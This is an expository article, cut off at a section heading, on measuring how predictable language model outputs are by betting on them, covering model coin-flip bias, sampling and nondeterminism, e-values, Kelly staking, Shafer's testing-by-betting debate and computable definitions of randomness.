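# Measuring how predictable an AI system's outputs are with betting and statistical tests

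## What does it mean to bet on a model's outputs?

Betting is a way to measure how predictable an AI system is. An evaluator, meaning an outside person or program that tries to forecast the system's outputs, starts with one unit of play money and bets part of it on each output before seeing it. The odds are fair under a stated hypothesis about the outputs, for example that they behave like tosses of a fair coin. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so an evaluator who wins a lot has good reason to doubt the hypothesis. Three literatures that seldom overlap are relevant here. Mathematicians have used betting to define random sequences, statisticians use it to test hypotheses, and a mostly recent group of experimenters studies how well people and programs can forecast language models. The experimenters usually report frequencies and p-values rather than winnings.

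### Five rounds

Suppose an evaluator repeatedly asks a language model to flip a coin, each time in a fresh conversation. The evaluator suspects that the model favours heads, so they bet half of their current money on heads in every round. The bets are at even odds, so a right guess wins the amount staked and a wrong guess loses it. The model's answers are heads, heads, tails, heads, heads.

| Round | Held before | Stake on heads | Answer | Held after |
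|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | heads | 1.500 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 0.750 | heads | 2.250 |
| 3 | 2.250 | 1.125 | tails | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 0.563 | heads | 1.688 |
| 5 | 1.688 | 0.844 | heads | 2.531 |

Ending with 2.53 units is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives four or more heads in five tosses about 19 percent of the time. The suspicion is reasonable, though. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a coin flip in 200 separate calls and got heads in 85 percent of them. They placed no bets, but the half-on-heads rule would have turned one unit into roughly 8 × 10²⁰ on their 170 heads and 30 tails. On an even split of 100 and 100, it would have left about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

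The evaluator's capital is the amount they hold after each round. It never falls below zero, because the evaluator never borrows. The betting strategy is the rule that sets the stakes, and it may use everything seen so far, which can determine whether the evaluator wins or loses. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) had models write out 20 flips in one reply, and GPT-4 at its least random setting often alternated strictly between heads and tails. On such a sequence, an evaluator who always bets half their capital on heads loses a quarter of it over every two flips, while one who bets half on the opposite of the last flip wins every time. So a claim that nobody could win by betting on a model's outputs must specify which strategies it covers.

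The even odds in the example are the baseline odds, meaning the probabilities at which the bets settle. They are also the hypothesis that the bettor is trying to discredit. If bets on GPT-4o settled at 85 to 15 instead, a unit on heads would return 1.18 and a unit on tails 6.67, and always backing heads would earn nothing on average. To profit, the evaluator would have to know something beyond the overall lean towards heads, such as when the tails come. Winnings therefore measure predictability beyond what the baseline already accounts for. Ordinary prose has no obvious baseline, as coin flips do, so the winnings depend heavily on which one is chosen. A baseline that treats all words as equally likely, for example, would be far too easy to beat.

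Forecasters usually keep score by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what then happened. Staking half of one's capital on heads at even odds has the same result as staking three quarters on heads and one quarter on tails, so it corresponds to a forecast of 75 percent heads. In natural logarithms, the log loss of that forecast is 0.29 for each head and 1.39 for the tail, or 2.54 over the five rounds (its closeness to the final capital of 2.53 is a coincidence). A forecast of 50 percent each time would have a total log loss of 3.47. The difference, 0.93, is the natural logarithm of the final capital, because capital measures the reduction in log loss relative to the baseline on a different scale.

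### Where the outputs come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token. At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. If token *i* has score ℓᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/T), where T is the temperature.

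If a model scores "heads" 1.73 higher than "tails" and rules out everything else, it answers heads 85 percent of the time at temperature 1, 97 percent at 0.5 and 70 percent at 2. At temperature 0, the sampler takes the top-scoring token, so every answer is heads. Raising the temperature flattens a lopsided distribution but often can't flatten it enough. Jang and Kim's group found score gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 on their tasks. They calculate that a gap of 14 would require a temperature near 17 to produce a 70/30 split, but the provider's maximum is 2. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, drop the unlikely tokens before the draw.

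The randomness in the draw comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number called the seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern serving software takes one noise value from this stream for each candidate token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who has the scores and the seed can repeat the calculation and get the same token.

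A model's outputs can vary even at temperature 0, where there should be no chance left. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 runs of one prompt, asking about Richard Feynman, on a large Qwen model at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server. A busy server processes requests in bigger batches, the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounded sums depend on that order. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size didn't affect the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

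Such repairs slow the system down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for its own version, which also lets users set a seed for each request and get repeatable text at temperatures above zero. Commercial services come with weaker guarantees. OpenAI's guide describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when users fix a seed, and Microsoft warns that its service's answers may still vary when the seed and the reported system configuration both match.

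### What there is to predict

An evaluator has to define what counts as one output before betting on it. It could be a token, a complete answer, a move in a game, or whether the system succeeded at a task. How the outputs are collected also matters. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, once as 1,000 numbers in a single reply and once as 1,000 separate calls. Within a single reply, the median model passed the statistical tests on 7 percent of the distributions. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. The difference makes sense because a model can adjust each number to the ones it has already written in the same reply, whereas a fresh call starts from the same scores every time.

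A bet on a model's outputs is a bet on the model together with a prompt and its settings, because even translating the prompt can change the result. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of random choices, reports that Kimi-k2.5 picked integers between −10 and 10 almost uniformly when the request was in English, but that its choices collapsed completely when the request was in Chinese.

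People also mean different things by "predictable". In the strongest sense, the evaluator knows the exact output in advance, as in the repaired Feynman runs. In a weaker sense, the evaluator knows only the probabilities. Knowing them may help a bettor a great deal or not at all, depending on the baseline. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still has no advantage when betting on it at even odds.

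In the third sense, the bet is only on a summary of the output, usually whether it was good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research agenda for forecasting AI systems, argues that this is often the right kind of predictability to want. In one of its examples, a client requesting a marketing speech hopes for text that nobody could have guessed, but would like to know beforehand that the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade its audience. Another example describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average score, 62.5 percent. One does worse as roads get more winding, another as fog gets thicker, and two fail in patterns that are hard to describe.

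The paper doesn't frame its car example as a betting problem, but we can do so by treating the score as a car's chance of arriving safely. If the baseline odds are 62.5 percent, an evaluator who knows only the average breaks even on all six cars. An evaluator who can also see the road ahead makes money on the first car and perhaps nothing on the last two.

An evaluator who knows a model's exact output may still not know a summary of it. For example, they might be able to reproduce a model's mathematical proof token by token without knowing whether the proof is correct.

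### What the evaluator can see

Most outsiders have only transcripts of prompts and answers, so they must estimate the model's probabilities from many repeated calls. For *Do Language Models Mix?*, a set of economic experiments on language models, Foster (2026) collected 120 replies per decision problem from commercial models. With that many replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points for an answer the model gives half the time. With 480 replies, it is still 4.5 points.

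An evaluator who can read a model's output probabilities doesn't need to estimate them from repeated samples. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines which numbers models pick when asked for a random one, and it measures the model's whole distribution over answers directly. An earlier study of the same question, by Coronado-Blázquez, needed 75,600 sampled calls. Providers limit access to these probabilities. OpenAI's interface, for example, can return the log probability of each token the model writes, along with a limited number of the most likely alternatives.

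Asking a model for its probabilities is no substitute for observing its outputs, because the two can differ. When Jang, Kim and Lee told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, it described that distribution correctly but answered A in all 200 calls.

A bettor with the fullest access has the weights (the numbers fixed by training that determine the scores), the seed and the sampler's settings. With these, Karvonen's team reproduced more than 98 percent of tokens exactly. The remaining 2 percent or so would still ruin a bettor who staked everything on every token. Outsiders rarely have this much access to commercial models. Foster notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose neither the weights nor all of the sampler settings for the three frontier models he used, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus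 4.7 ignores any temperature that a user sets.

Suppose a model gives heads and tails exactly equal probability. An evaluator who has only transcripts can't expect to profit at even odds, and seeing the probabilities doesn't help. An evaluator who has the weights and the random seed can compute each flip in advance and bet everything on it, turning 1 unit into 32 over five rounds unless a rounding difference changes a result. The model and its outputs are the same in each case. Predictability therefore depends on both the model and the evaluator, and a figure for the model alone makes little sense.

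Whether an evaluator can predict a model's outputs can depend on a small detail of the prompt. Foster had models play matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two actions, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. He varied which action the prompt listed first. In one version of the game, Gemma 4, a Google model with public weights, reasoned about its choice and then took the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Because each action came first in half of the prompts, the model chose each one half the time. If the prompts are shuffled, the choices look much like fair coin flips to an evaluator who sees only the actions, but an evaluator who also sees the prompts can win every bet by betting on the first-listed action.

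### Why anyone would want to know

Operators want to know where a system will fail before they rely on it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* ties trust, legal liability, human control and safety to this kind of foresight. An operator can keep a system away from cases where a forecaster expects it to fail, and a court deciding whether a harm was foreseeable needs some standard of what a diligent forecaster could have foreseen. Auditors have a narrower use for prediction, which is to check that a third-party provider is really running the model a customer is renting, at the stated settings. If someone can make money betting on the outputs at odds set by the advertised model's probabilities, that is evidence that the provider is running a different model or different settings.

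In strategic settings, people want their decisions to be unpredictable. Shops hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers can't anticipate prices, and tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion. Anyone who delegates such a decision to a language model wants people who bet on its outputs to lose. Foster also worries that, because many users delegate to the same model, an opponent who learns to predict its outputs against one user could exploit the others, at least when the prompts and settings are similar. This concern applies less to human decision-makers.

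## How do winnings become evidence that outputs are predictable?

An evaluator who has turned one unit into twenty may have found a pattern in a model's outputs or may have been lucky. The winnings are evidence of a pattern only if luck rarely produces them. When the baseline odds are correct, the chance of ever reaching twenty units is at most one in twenty, whatever betting strategy the evaluator uses.

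### Capital as a ratio of two forecasts

Let p stand for the baseline probabilities and q for the evaluator's forecast. Before each output, both give a probability to every possible output, in light of everything seen so far. Fair odds pay 1/p(x) for each unit staked on output x. An evaluator who spreads all their capital over the possible outputs in proportion to q therefore ends the round with q(x)/p(x) times what they held before. Starting from one unit, their capital after n outputs is

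Kₙ = q(x₁)/p(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁)/p(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁,…,xₙ₋₁)/p(xₙ | x₁,…,xₙ₋₁).

In the five-round example, the forecast was 75 percent heads, so the factor is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 after heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 after tails. Four heads and one tail give 1.5⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 2.53.

Statisticians call this product a likelihood ratio. A capital of 20 means that the evaluator's forecast gave the whole record twenty times the probability that the baseline gave it. Shafer (2021) shows in *Testing by betting* that, conversely, every bet implies a forecast. Suppose a bet costs one unit and pays S(x) when the output is x, where S(x) is never negative because the bettor never borrows. At fair odds, the expected payoff under the baseline p equals the price, so the values S(x)p(x) add up to one and form a probability distribution, which Shafer calls the bet's implied alternative. Others can then judge whether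 that forecast is plausible, even if the bettor chose the bet on a whim.

### How far luck can go

Suppose the outputs follow the baseline. The expected value of the next factor is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x) over all possible outputs. The p's cancel, leaving the sum of q(x), which is one. So the evaluator's expected capital after the next bet equals what they hold now, no matter what has happened so far or how they choose their forecast.

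A process with this property is called a martingale. Casino-goers in the late nineteenth century used the word for almost any betting strategy, according to Shafer. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville applied it to the capital that a strategy produces. By Ville's inequality, if the baseline is correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

To prove it, suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as their capital reaches 1/α. This is still a betting strategy, one that stakes nothing after that point, so their expected capital after n outputs is still one unit. Let A be the chance that they have stopped by then. They hold at least 1/α if they have stopped and at least zero otherwise, so their expected capital is at least A/α. Since it equals one, A can't exceed α. This holds for every n, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α can't exceed α either.

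The inequality gives a test that rejects the baseline the first time the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 20. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) traces such tests back to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

The capital at any moment is an e-value, a non-negative score whose expected value under the baseline is at most one. The "e" stands for expectation. An average of e-values is always an e-value, even when all of them come from the same outputs. An evaluator with three hunches about a model's coin flips can therefore split one unit of starting capital equally among them. Their total capital will be the average of what the three hunches would have produced starting with one unit each, so it is also an e-value.

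### Why the evaluator may look at any time

A p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance. For instance, an evaluator might collect many coin flips in ten equal batches and, after each batch, compute a p-value for all the flips so far. Even with a fair coin, they have about a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one p-value below 5 percent. If they keep adding batches and checking forever, they are certain to see one eventually. Statisticians call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

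Ville's inequality applies no matter when the evaluator checks their capital, so they can check it after each output, stop when it reaches 20, or collect more outputs if it is at 12. A second team can also continue the test using the first team's capital as its starting stake, even if nobody planned a second study.

The evaluator can also choose what to ask next based on the results so far. Sandoval and colleagues prove that choosing this way doesn't raise the false-alarm rate in tests where the experimenter picks one of several data sources at a time, such as different doses of a drug. For a language model, the sources could be prompts, and the hypothesis could be that the baseline odds are right for all of them. Sandoval and colleagues also give a selection rule under which capital eventually grows as fast as if the experimenter had known from the start which source was most informative.

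The evaluator must declare each stake before seeing the output and count every unit staked. Shafer describes a scientist who tries twenty slightly different chemicals and gets a result significant at 5 percent only on the last. In betting terms, she staked one unit on each chemical, lost the first nineteen bets and got back twenty units on the last, so she only broke even. The same applies to an evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports only the one that looked predictable.

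A p-value of 5 percent is weaker evidence than a capital of 20. The evaluator would have turned one unit into 20 by betting it all on a result at least as extreme as the one observed, but they didn't know that result in advance. To correct for this, Shafer suggests converting a p-value p into a capital of 1/√p − 1, which has an expected value of one when the hypothesis is true and p is uniformly distributed. A p-value of 5 percent then converts to a capital of about 3.5, and a p-value of 1 percent to 9.

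A similar discount applies to an evaluator whose capital climbs to 30 and then falls back to 4. They can't claim to have finished with 30, because they kept betting. They can report that their capital once reached 30, but that amounts to reporting a p-value of 1/30, since the chance of ever reaching 30 is at most 1 in 30 under the baseline. Shafer's conversion makes that p-value equivalent to a capital of about 4.5.

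### How much to stake

Ville's inequality limits what an evaluator can win when the baseline is right. When it is wrong, the stakes determine how quickly they win. Suppose that a model's flips are independent and come up heads 60 percent of the time, while bets settle at even odds. An evaluator who stakes a fraction f of their capital on heads multiplies it by 1 + f after heads and by 1 − f after tails. The average growth in the base-2 logarithm of their capital is

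g(f) = 0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f)

per flip. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The growth is then 0.029 bits per flip, where one bit means a doubling of capital. Multiplying capital by 20 takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, or about 149 flips at this rate.

Other stakes do worse, even though larger ones bring more money on average:

| Share staked on heads | Growth per flip, in bits | Average capital after 149 flips | Capital if 60 percent of the flips are heads |
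|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 19 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 345 | 20 |
| 0.4 | −0.004 | 96,000 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.049 | 1.5 million | 0.006 |

The averages are so high because a few extremely lucky evaluators would make enormous sums. An evaluator who stakes half their capital on each flip loses almost everything in a typical run, even though every bet is favourable.

In 1956, John L. Kelly Jr. explained why logarithms are useful here. Each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by some factor, and the logarithms of these factors add, so the law of large numbers applies to their sum. Kelly noted that maximising average winnings does make sense for a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Evaluators, however, do reinvest, because the evidence from each output multiplies the evidence from earlier ones.

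The same reasoning works for any number of possible outputs. If r is the true distribution, the expected growth per bet is

Σ r(x) log₂[q(x)/p(x)] = D(r‖p) − D(r‖q).

Here D(r‖p) = Σ r(x) log₂[r(x)/p(x)] is the relative entropy between r and p, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The evaluator maximises growth by setting q equal to r, which makes D(r‖q) zero. This means spreading their capital according to the true probabilities, whatever the odds. Growth is then D(r‖p), the relative entropy between the true distribution and the baseline. An evaluator with an imperfect forecast still makes money in the long run if their forecast is closer to the truth than the baseline is, although learning the true probabilities takes time and reduces growth.

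As in the five-round example, this is also the gap in log loss. The baseline's log loss is 1 bit per flip, and a forecast of 60 percent heads averages 0.971 bits, so the gap is 0.029 bits. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) argue in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that, among scoring rules that reward only honest probabilities, log loss is the only one whose score differences turn into a valid betting process.

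The figure of 149 flips is typical but not guaranteed, because ordinary variation in the number of heads can easily raise or lower the final capital by a factor of about 11. A stronger bias takes far fewer flips to detect. An evaluator who knew beforehand that GPT-4o gives heads 85 percent of the time would gain 0.39 bits per flip and typically reach 20 units after about 11 flips.

An evaluator can also calculate before the first bet how much they would make if their own forecast were right, which Shafer calls the implied target. With a stake of 0.2, the implied target is 20 for 149 flips but only about 1.2 for ten, so a ten-flip study can't be expected to show much even if the forecast is right.

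Total capital measures how strong the evidence against the baseline is, while growth per bet measures how predictable the outputs are. In the published discussion of Shafer's paper, the statistician Priyantha Wijayatunga gives an example with 104,490,000 trials, of which 50.018 percent were successes. An evaluator who knew that frequency in advance and bet at even odds would have turned one unit into nearly 700. That result is strong evidence that the chance of success isn't exactly one half. But the growth is about 0.00000009 bits per trial, so for almost any practical purpose the trials are as unpredictable as fair coin flips.

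Shafer addresses this problem by settling bets at less favourable odds. The baseline could be a range, say 49 to 51 percent, instead of a single probability. The evaluator would then pay for either heads or tails as if it had a 51 percent chance. They would make money only if the chance of heads differed from one half by enough to matter.

### What the baseline decides

The simplest baseline treats all possible outputs as equally likely. It suits a model asked for a fair coin flip or a random digit. With k possible outputs, the best achievable growth is log₂ k minus the entropy of the outputs, where the entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

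An evaluator can also settle bets at the probabilities the model was told to follow, which tests whether it follows instructions. Suppose a model perfectly follows an instruction to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent. An evaluator gains about 0.12 bits per answer at even odds but nothing at 70 to 30 odds. GPT-4o always answered A when given this instruction, so an evaluator who staked everything on A each time would have passed 20 units at the ninth answer, even at 70 to 30 odds.

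The baseline can also come from a rival forecaster, who may revise their methods as they go. Shafer's example is a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast. This forecaster has no overall probability model to test, but a sceptic can still buy bets at the forecaster's prices every day. If the sceptic turns one dollar into a thousand over a year or two, that is evidence that the forecasts are poor.

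Betting against a rival forecaster measures only relative skill. Suppose two forecasters each start with capital 1 and bet against each other, and they give probabilities p and q to each output that occurs. The first ends with the product of p/q over all outputs and the second with the product of q/p, so their final capitals are reciprocals. One of them may win a large amount only because the other forecasts badly.

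An evaluator may also want to test many baselines at once, such as every baseline in which a model's coin flips are independent and have a fixed probability of heads. The evaluator can imagine a separate account for each possible probability, settle bets in each account at the odds implied by that probability, and report the smallest balance. Shafer uses this rule for hypotheses that cover many distributions.

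Suppose an evaluator bets this way on one of GPT-4's strictly alternating runs of 20 flips, giving the first flip even chances and then always forecasting a 75 percent chance of a switch. Their smallest balance, in the fair-coin account, is 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200, so no fixed lean toward heads or tails can explain the pattern.

Under a baseline of even odds on every flip, heads and tails are equally common, and nothing the evaluator can see beforehand helps to predict the next flip. Gemma 4 always took the first-listed action in Foster's matching pennies experiment, so an evaluator who can read the prompts would turn a capital of 1 into 32 in five bets, discrediting that baseline.

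### From guessing letters to reporting bets

In 1951, Claude Shannon measured how predictable written English is by having people guess a text one letter at a time and recording how many guesses each letter took. He estimated from these counts that English has an entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who has seen the previous hundred characters.

The number of guesses shows the order in which a person ranks the possible letters, but not how confident they are. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King therefore asked people to bet on the next character. Their alphabet had 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, and a winning bet paid 27 for 1. This is the uniform baseline with k = 27, so subtracting the growth rate of a bettor's capital, in bits per character, from log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, gives an estimate of the entropy. The estimate was about 1.3 bits per character,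 which corresponds to capital growing roughly elevenfold with every character.

Cover and King's estimate is reliable only if the bettors know the true probabilities. A less skilled bettor wins less, which makes the text look less predictable than it is. In the long run, a bettor's winnings therefore give an upper limit on the entropy. Likewise, when an evaluator bets on a language model's outputs, the outputs are at least as predictable as the winnings indicate.

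Cover and King used betting to measure a quantity, while Shafer wants scientists to use it to report test results in place of p-values. He thinks p-values are too complicated for most audiences, while everyone understands that a winning bettor may have been lucky. In his reply to critics, he imagines telling a teenager that a professor bet against her weather app's rainfall predictions for a year and turned $1 into $10. He expects her to remember this better than a statement about how often a statistical model would produce such inaccurate predictions. As a rough scale, he suggests that multiplying capital by 5 deserves attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

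He also argues that p-values can mislead. In one of his examples, a measurement has a standard deviation of 10, and its mean is 0 under the hypothesis and 37 under the alternative. The observed value is 16.5, which gives a p-value just under 5 percent, so a conventional test rejects the hypothesis. But 16.5 is closer to 0 than to 37, and someone who bet on the alternative would have lost more than half their money.

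### Objections to betting scores

In one of the more than twenty written comments published with the paper, the statistician Ryan Martin objected that betting throws away evidence, because a valid betting score must be smaller than one divided by the p-value. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) illustrates how much can get lost in converting between the two scales. Shafer's formula turns a p-value of 0.5 percent into a betting score of about 13. The best valid way to convert back is to divide one by the score, which gives a p-value of 7.6 percent, not significant even at the 5 percent level. Vovk concludes that the two methods should complement each other. Martin's objection has some force for an evaluator who has a fixed set of transcripts and doesn't want to collect more, but less when outputs keep arriving and several people may look at them.

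Others doubted that betting is easier to understand. Christian Hennig pointed out that many people are uncomfortable with gambling or unfamiliar with it, and that real betting behaviour is often irrational. Participants in the live discussion asked for experiments on whether people understand betting scores better. Shafer offered the teenager and her weather app as an illustration, but he had no experimental results.

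Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised the more basic problem that many scores are possible and a researcher needs a reason for choosing one. Shafer had called the choice of formula for converting p-values "fundamentally arbitrary". Greenland disagreed and thought Shafer's formula was unnatural. He preferred the surprisal, −log p, which people already use to measure information. He also wanted to see real examples in which the study's goals justified the score and the background assumptions were uncertain.

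Shafer replied that he wanted to test hypotheses and combine the results, which requires a score with an expected value of one when the hypothesis is true. Surprisal in bits doesn't qualify, because its expected value is about 1.44. Surprisal in natural logarithms does, but a score of 10 would then require a p-value of about 0.00005, which is much stricter than statistical convention. Under Shafer's formula, a score of 10 requires a p-value of about 0.008, close to the 0.01 in a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

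This answers the narrow objection. An evaluator can also avoid the issue by betting on outputs from the start, because they then have no p-value to convert. They still have to justify their forecast. If they have a specific suspicion about the model, they can use Kelly's argument to decide how to bet on it. If they have several, they can divide their capital among bets on each.

Judith ter Schure, an applied statistician, suggested instead, in the same discussion, betting on the smallest effect one would be unwilling to miss. An operator who would accept a model that picks heads 51 percent of the time, but not 55 percent, would bet as if the figure were 55. They would slowly lose money if the true figure were 51 and make money if it were 55. This ties the score to the purpose of the study, as Greenland wanted.

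Greenland's point about uncertain assumptions is harder to dismiss. Shafer replied that such uncertainty concerns how people make predictions, and that a large win discredits the predictions however they were made. That is true, but a win doesn't show which assumption failed. A fair-coin baseline for repeated calls to a model assumes that heads and tails are equally likely and that the answers are independent. An evaluator might beat it because the model returns heads more often than tails, or because the provider stores an answer and returns it whenever someone repeats the prompt. The evaluator would need to bet against other baselines to find out which.

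Losing money is even less informative. The baseline may be right, or the evaluator may have bet on the wrong pattern, in which case Shafer advises trying a different bet. He would treat a failure to win as support for the baseline only if the bettor was so capable, and had so much data, that nobody else could be expected to succeed.

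## Which betting strategies must a sequence withstand to count as unpredictable?

No sequence can withstand every possible betting strategy, because for any series of coin flips there is a strategy that happens to stake everything on the right side every time. Mathematicians therefore consider only strategies that a computer could carry out, but they disagree about what "carry out" should mean. They mostly study infinite sequences of coin flips with bets at even odds, and count a strategy as winning if its capital grows without bound.

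### From selecting flips to betting on them

In 1919, the mathematician Richard von Mises defined random sequences without using stakes. In a random sequence of coin flips, the share of heads must settle at a limit, and that limit must stay the same when someone counts only some of the flips, provided they decide whether to count each one before seeing it. They might count every third flip, or every flip that follows three tails in a row. Von Mises called this second condition the impossibility of a gambling system.

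Richard von Mises didn't say exactly which selection rules a random sequence must withstand. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that for any list of rules numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a fair coin will, with probability one, produce a sequence that withstands every rule on the list. In 1940, Alonzo Church suggested using the rules that a computer can follow.

Jean Ville had already found a flaw in 1939. He showed that for any such list of rules, there is a sequence in which the share of heads approaches half in every set of flips the rules select, but heads never outnumber tails. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never take the lead is zero over infinitely many flips and about 2.5 percent over 1,000.

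A bettor can exploit Ville's sequence by starting with one unit and betting one unit on tails every time. Their capital is always one plus the lead of tails over heads, and they never go broke because tails never fall behind. The lead grows without limit. Suppose that from some point on it never fell below 3 but kept returning to 3. Each time it stood at 3, the next flip would have to be tails, because heads would reduce it to 2. The rule "after that point, take the flips where the lead is 3" would then select only tails, which is impossible because Ville's sequence passes all rules of this kind. The same argument works for any other number, so however large a number is chosen, the lead eventually stays above it.

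Ville's remedy was to replace selection rules with betting strategies, which detect everything that selection rules do. If a computable rule picks out flips that come up heads 60 percent of the time, a bettor can stake money on those flips alone and get rich at the rate Kelly calculated. Betting strategies also detect patterns that selection rules miss. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2021) notes that a sequence can satisfy Church's version of von Mises's definition even though a computable betting strategy wins on it.

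Sequences that withstand every computable strategy exist, and a fair coin almost always produces one. By Ville's inequality, any single strategy has probability zero of winning unlimited money from a fair coin. Each computable strategy is a program, and programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When events can be numbered this way and each has probability zero, the probability that at least one of them happens is also zero.

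### Four definitions

Under each standard definition, a sequence is random if no betting strategy of a certain kind wins on it. The definitions differ in what the strategy must be able to do and in what counts as winning.

| Definition | Strategies allowed | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Schnorr randomness | Programs that always name their next bet | Capital exceeds a computable growth schedule infinitely often |
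| Computable randomness | Programs that always name their next bet | Capital exceeds every limit |
| Partial computable randomness | Programs that may hang on some histories without naming a bet | Capital exceeds every limit, on a sequence where the program never hangs |
| Martin-Löf randomness | Programs that only produce rising lower estimates of the capital | Capital exceeds every limit |

The definitions get stricter from top to bottom. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is also random in the other three senses, every partial computably random sequence is computably random, and every computably random sequence is Schnorr random. None of these implications holds in reverse.

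In the German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr's definition, a growth schedule is a function, such as log₂ n, that a program can compute and that eventually passes every number. The schedule may grow extremely slowly, but some strategies win more slowly than any such schedule. A strategy might recognise good opportunities when they come, while the waits between them grow faster than any program can predict. Its capital would grow without limit, but Schnorr didn't count winnings that came this slowly.

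Unlike the strategies in the first two rows, a partial strategy can, for example, read the last hundred flips as a computer program, run it and bet on whatever it prints. If the program never stops, the strategy never bets again, but this doesn't matter as long as it happens only on sequences other than the one the bettor faces.

### Capital that nobody can calculate

In his original 1966 definition of randomness, Per Martin-Löf used statistical tests instead of bets. In each test, a program lists, for every number m, finite runs of opening flips that a fair coin produces with a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if, for every m, it begins with one of the listed runs, and it is Martin-Löf random if it fails no such test. *Probabilistic vs Deterministic Gamblers* (Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Steifer, 2021) uses a similar definition of Schnorr randomness in one of its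 proofs, but there each list is finite and the program signals when it is complete. Martin-Löf's lists may go on forever, so someone checking a sequence that hasn't matched a listed run yet can't tell whether it will match a later one.

Schnorr and Leonid Levin translated Martin-Löf's definition into betting terms. In place of the endless lists, a program prints endless estimates of the capital a bettor would hold after each possible history. The estimates never exceed the true figure and rise towards it, but nothing indicates how close they are.

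This makes it impossible to place the bets. Suppose a bettor with one unit is deciding how to bet on the next flip. After an hour, the program has established that the bettor should end up with at least 0.9 units after heads and at least 0.3 after tails, which suggests betting on heads. A day later, the lower bound for tails has risen to 1.1, so the right bet was on tails. However long the bettor waits, the indicated bet might still change.

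The estimates are still useful for judging a finished record. If the program establishes that the capital on a record is at least 1,000, later calculations can only raise that figure. Vovk and Shen likewise note in *Prequential Randomness* that when a test of this type discovers an anomaly, the discovery is permanent. So a Martin-Löf test suits an auditor with plenty of time better than a gambler who has to act before the next flip.

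The definition is also equivalent to one about compression. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. According to the Levin–Schnorr theorem, the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly the sequences X for which some constant d satisfies, for every n,

K(first n bits of X) ≥ n − d.

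In other words, no program shortens the beginning of the sequence by more than a fixed number of bits.

To connect compression with betting, suppose a bettor divides one unit among all programs, giving 2⁻ᵏ to each program of k bits. The restriction on the language ensures that the shares add up to at most one. The bettor then stakes each share on whatever its program prints. If a 400-bit program prints the first 1,000 flips, its share of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ doubles 1,000 times and becomes 2⁶⁰⁰. Each bit saved by compression therefore doubles the bettor's final capital. Conversely, a bettor who starts with one unit can reach 2ᶜ units on at most one in 2ᶜ strings of a given length. One can therefore identify such a string by its position in a list of all the strings that reach 2ᶜ, which takes roughly c fewer bits than writing it out.

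Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general method can identify them, so the bettor never knows how much of their money will end up on heads.

### A sequence that only the uncomputable bettor beats

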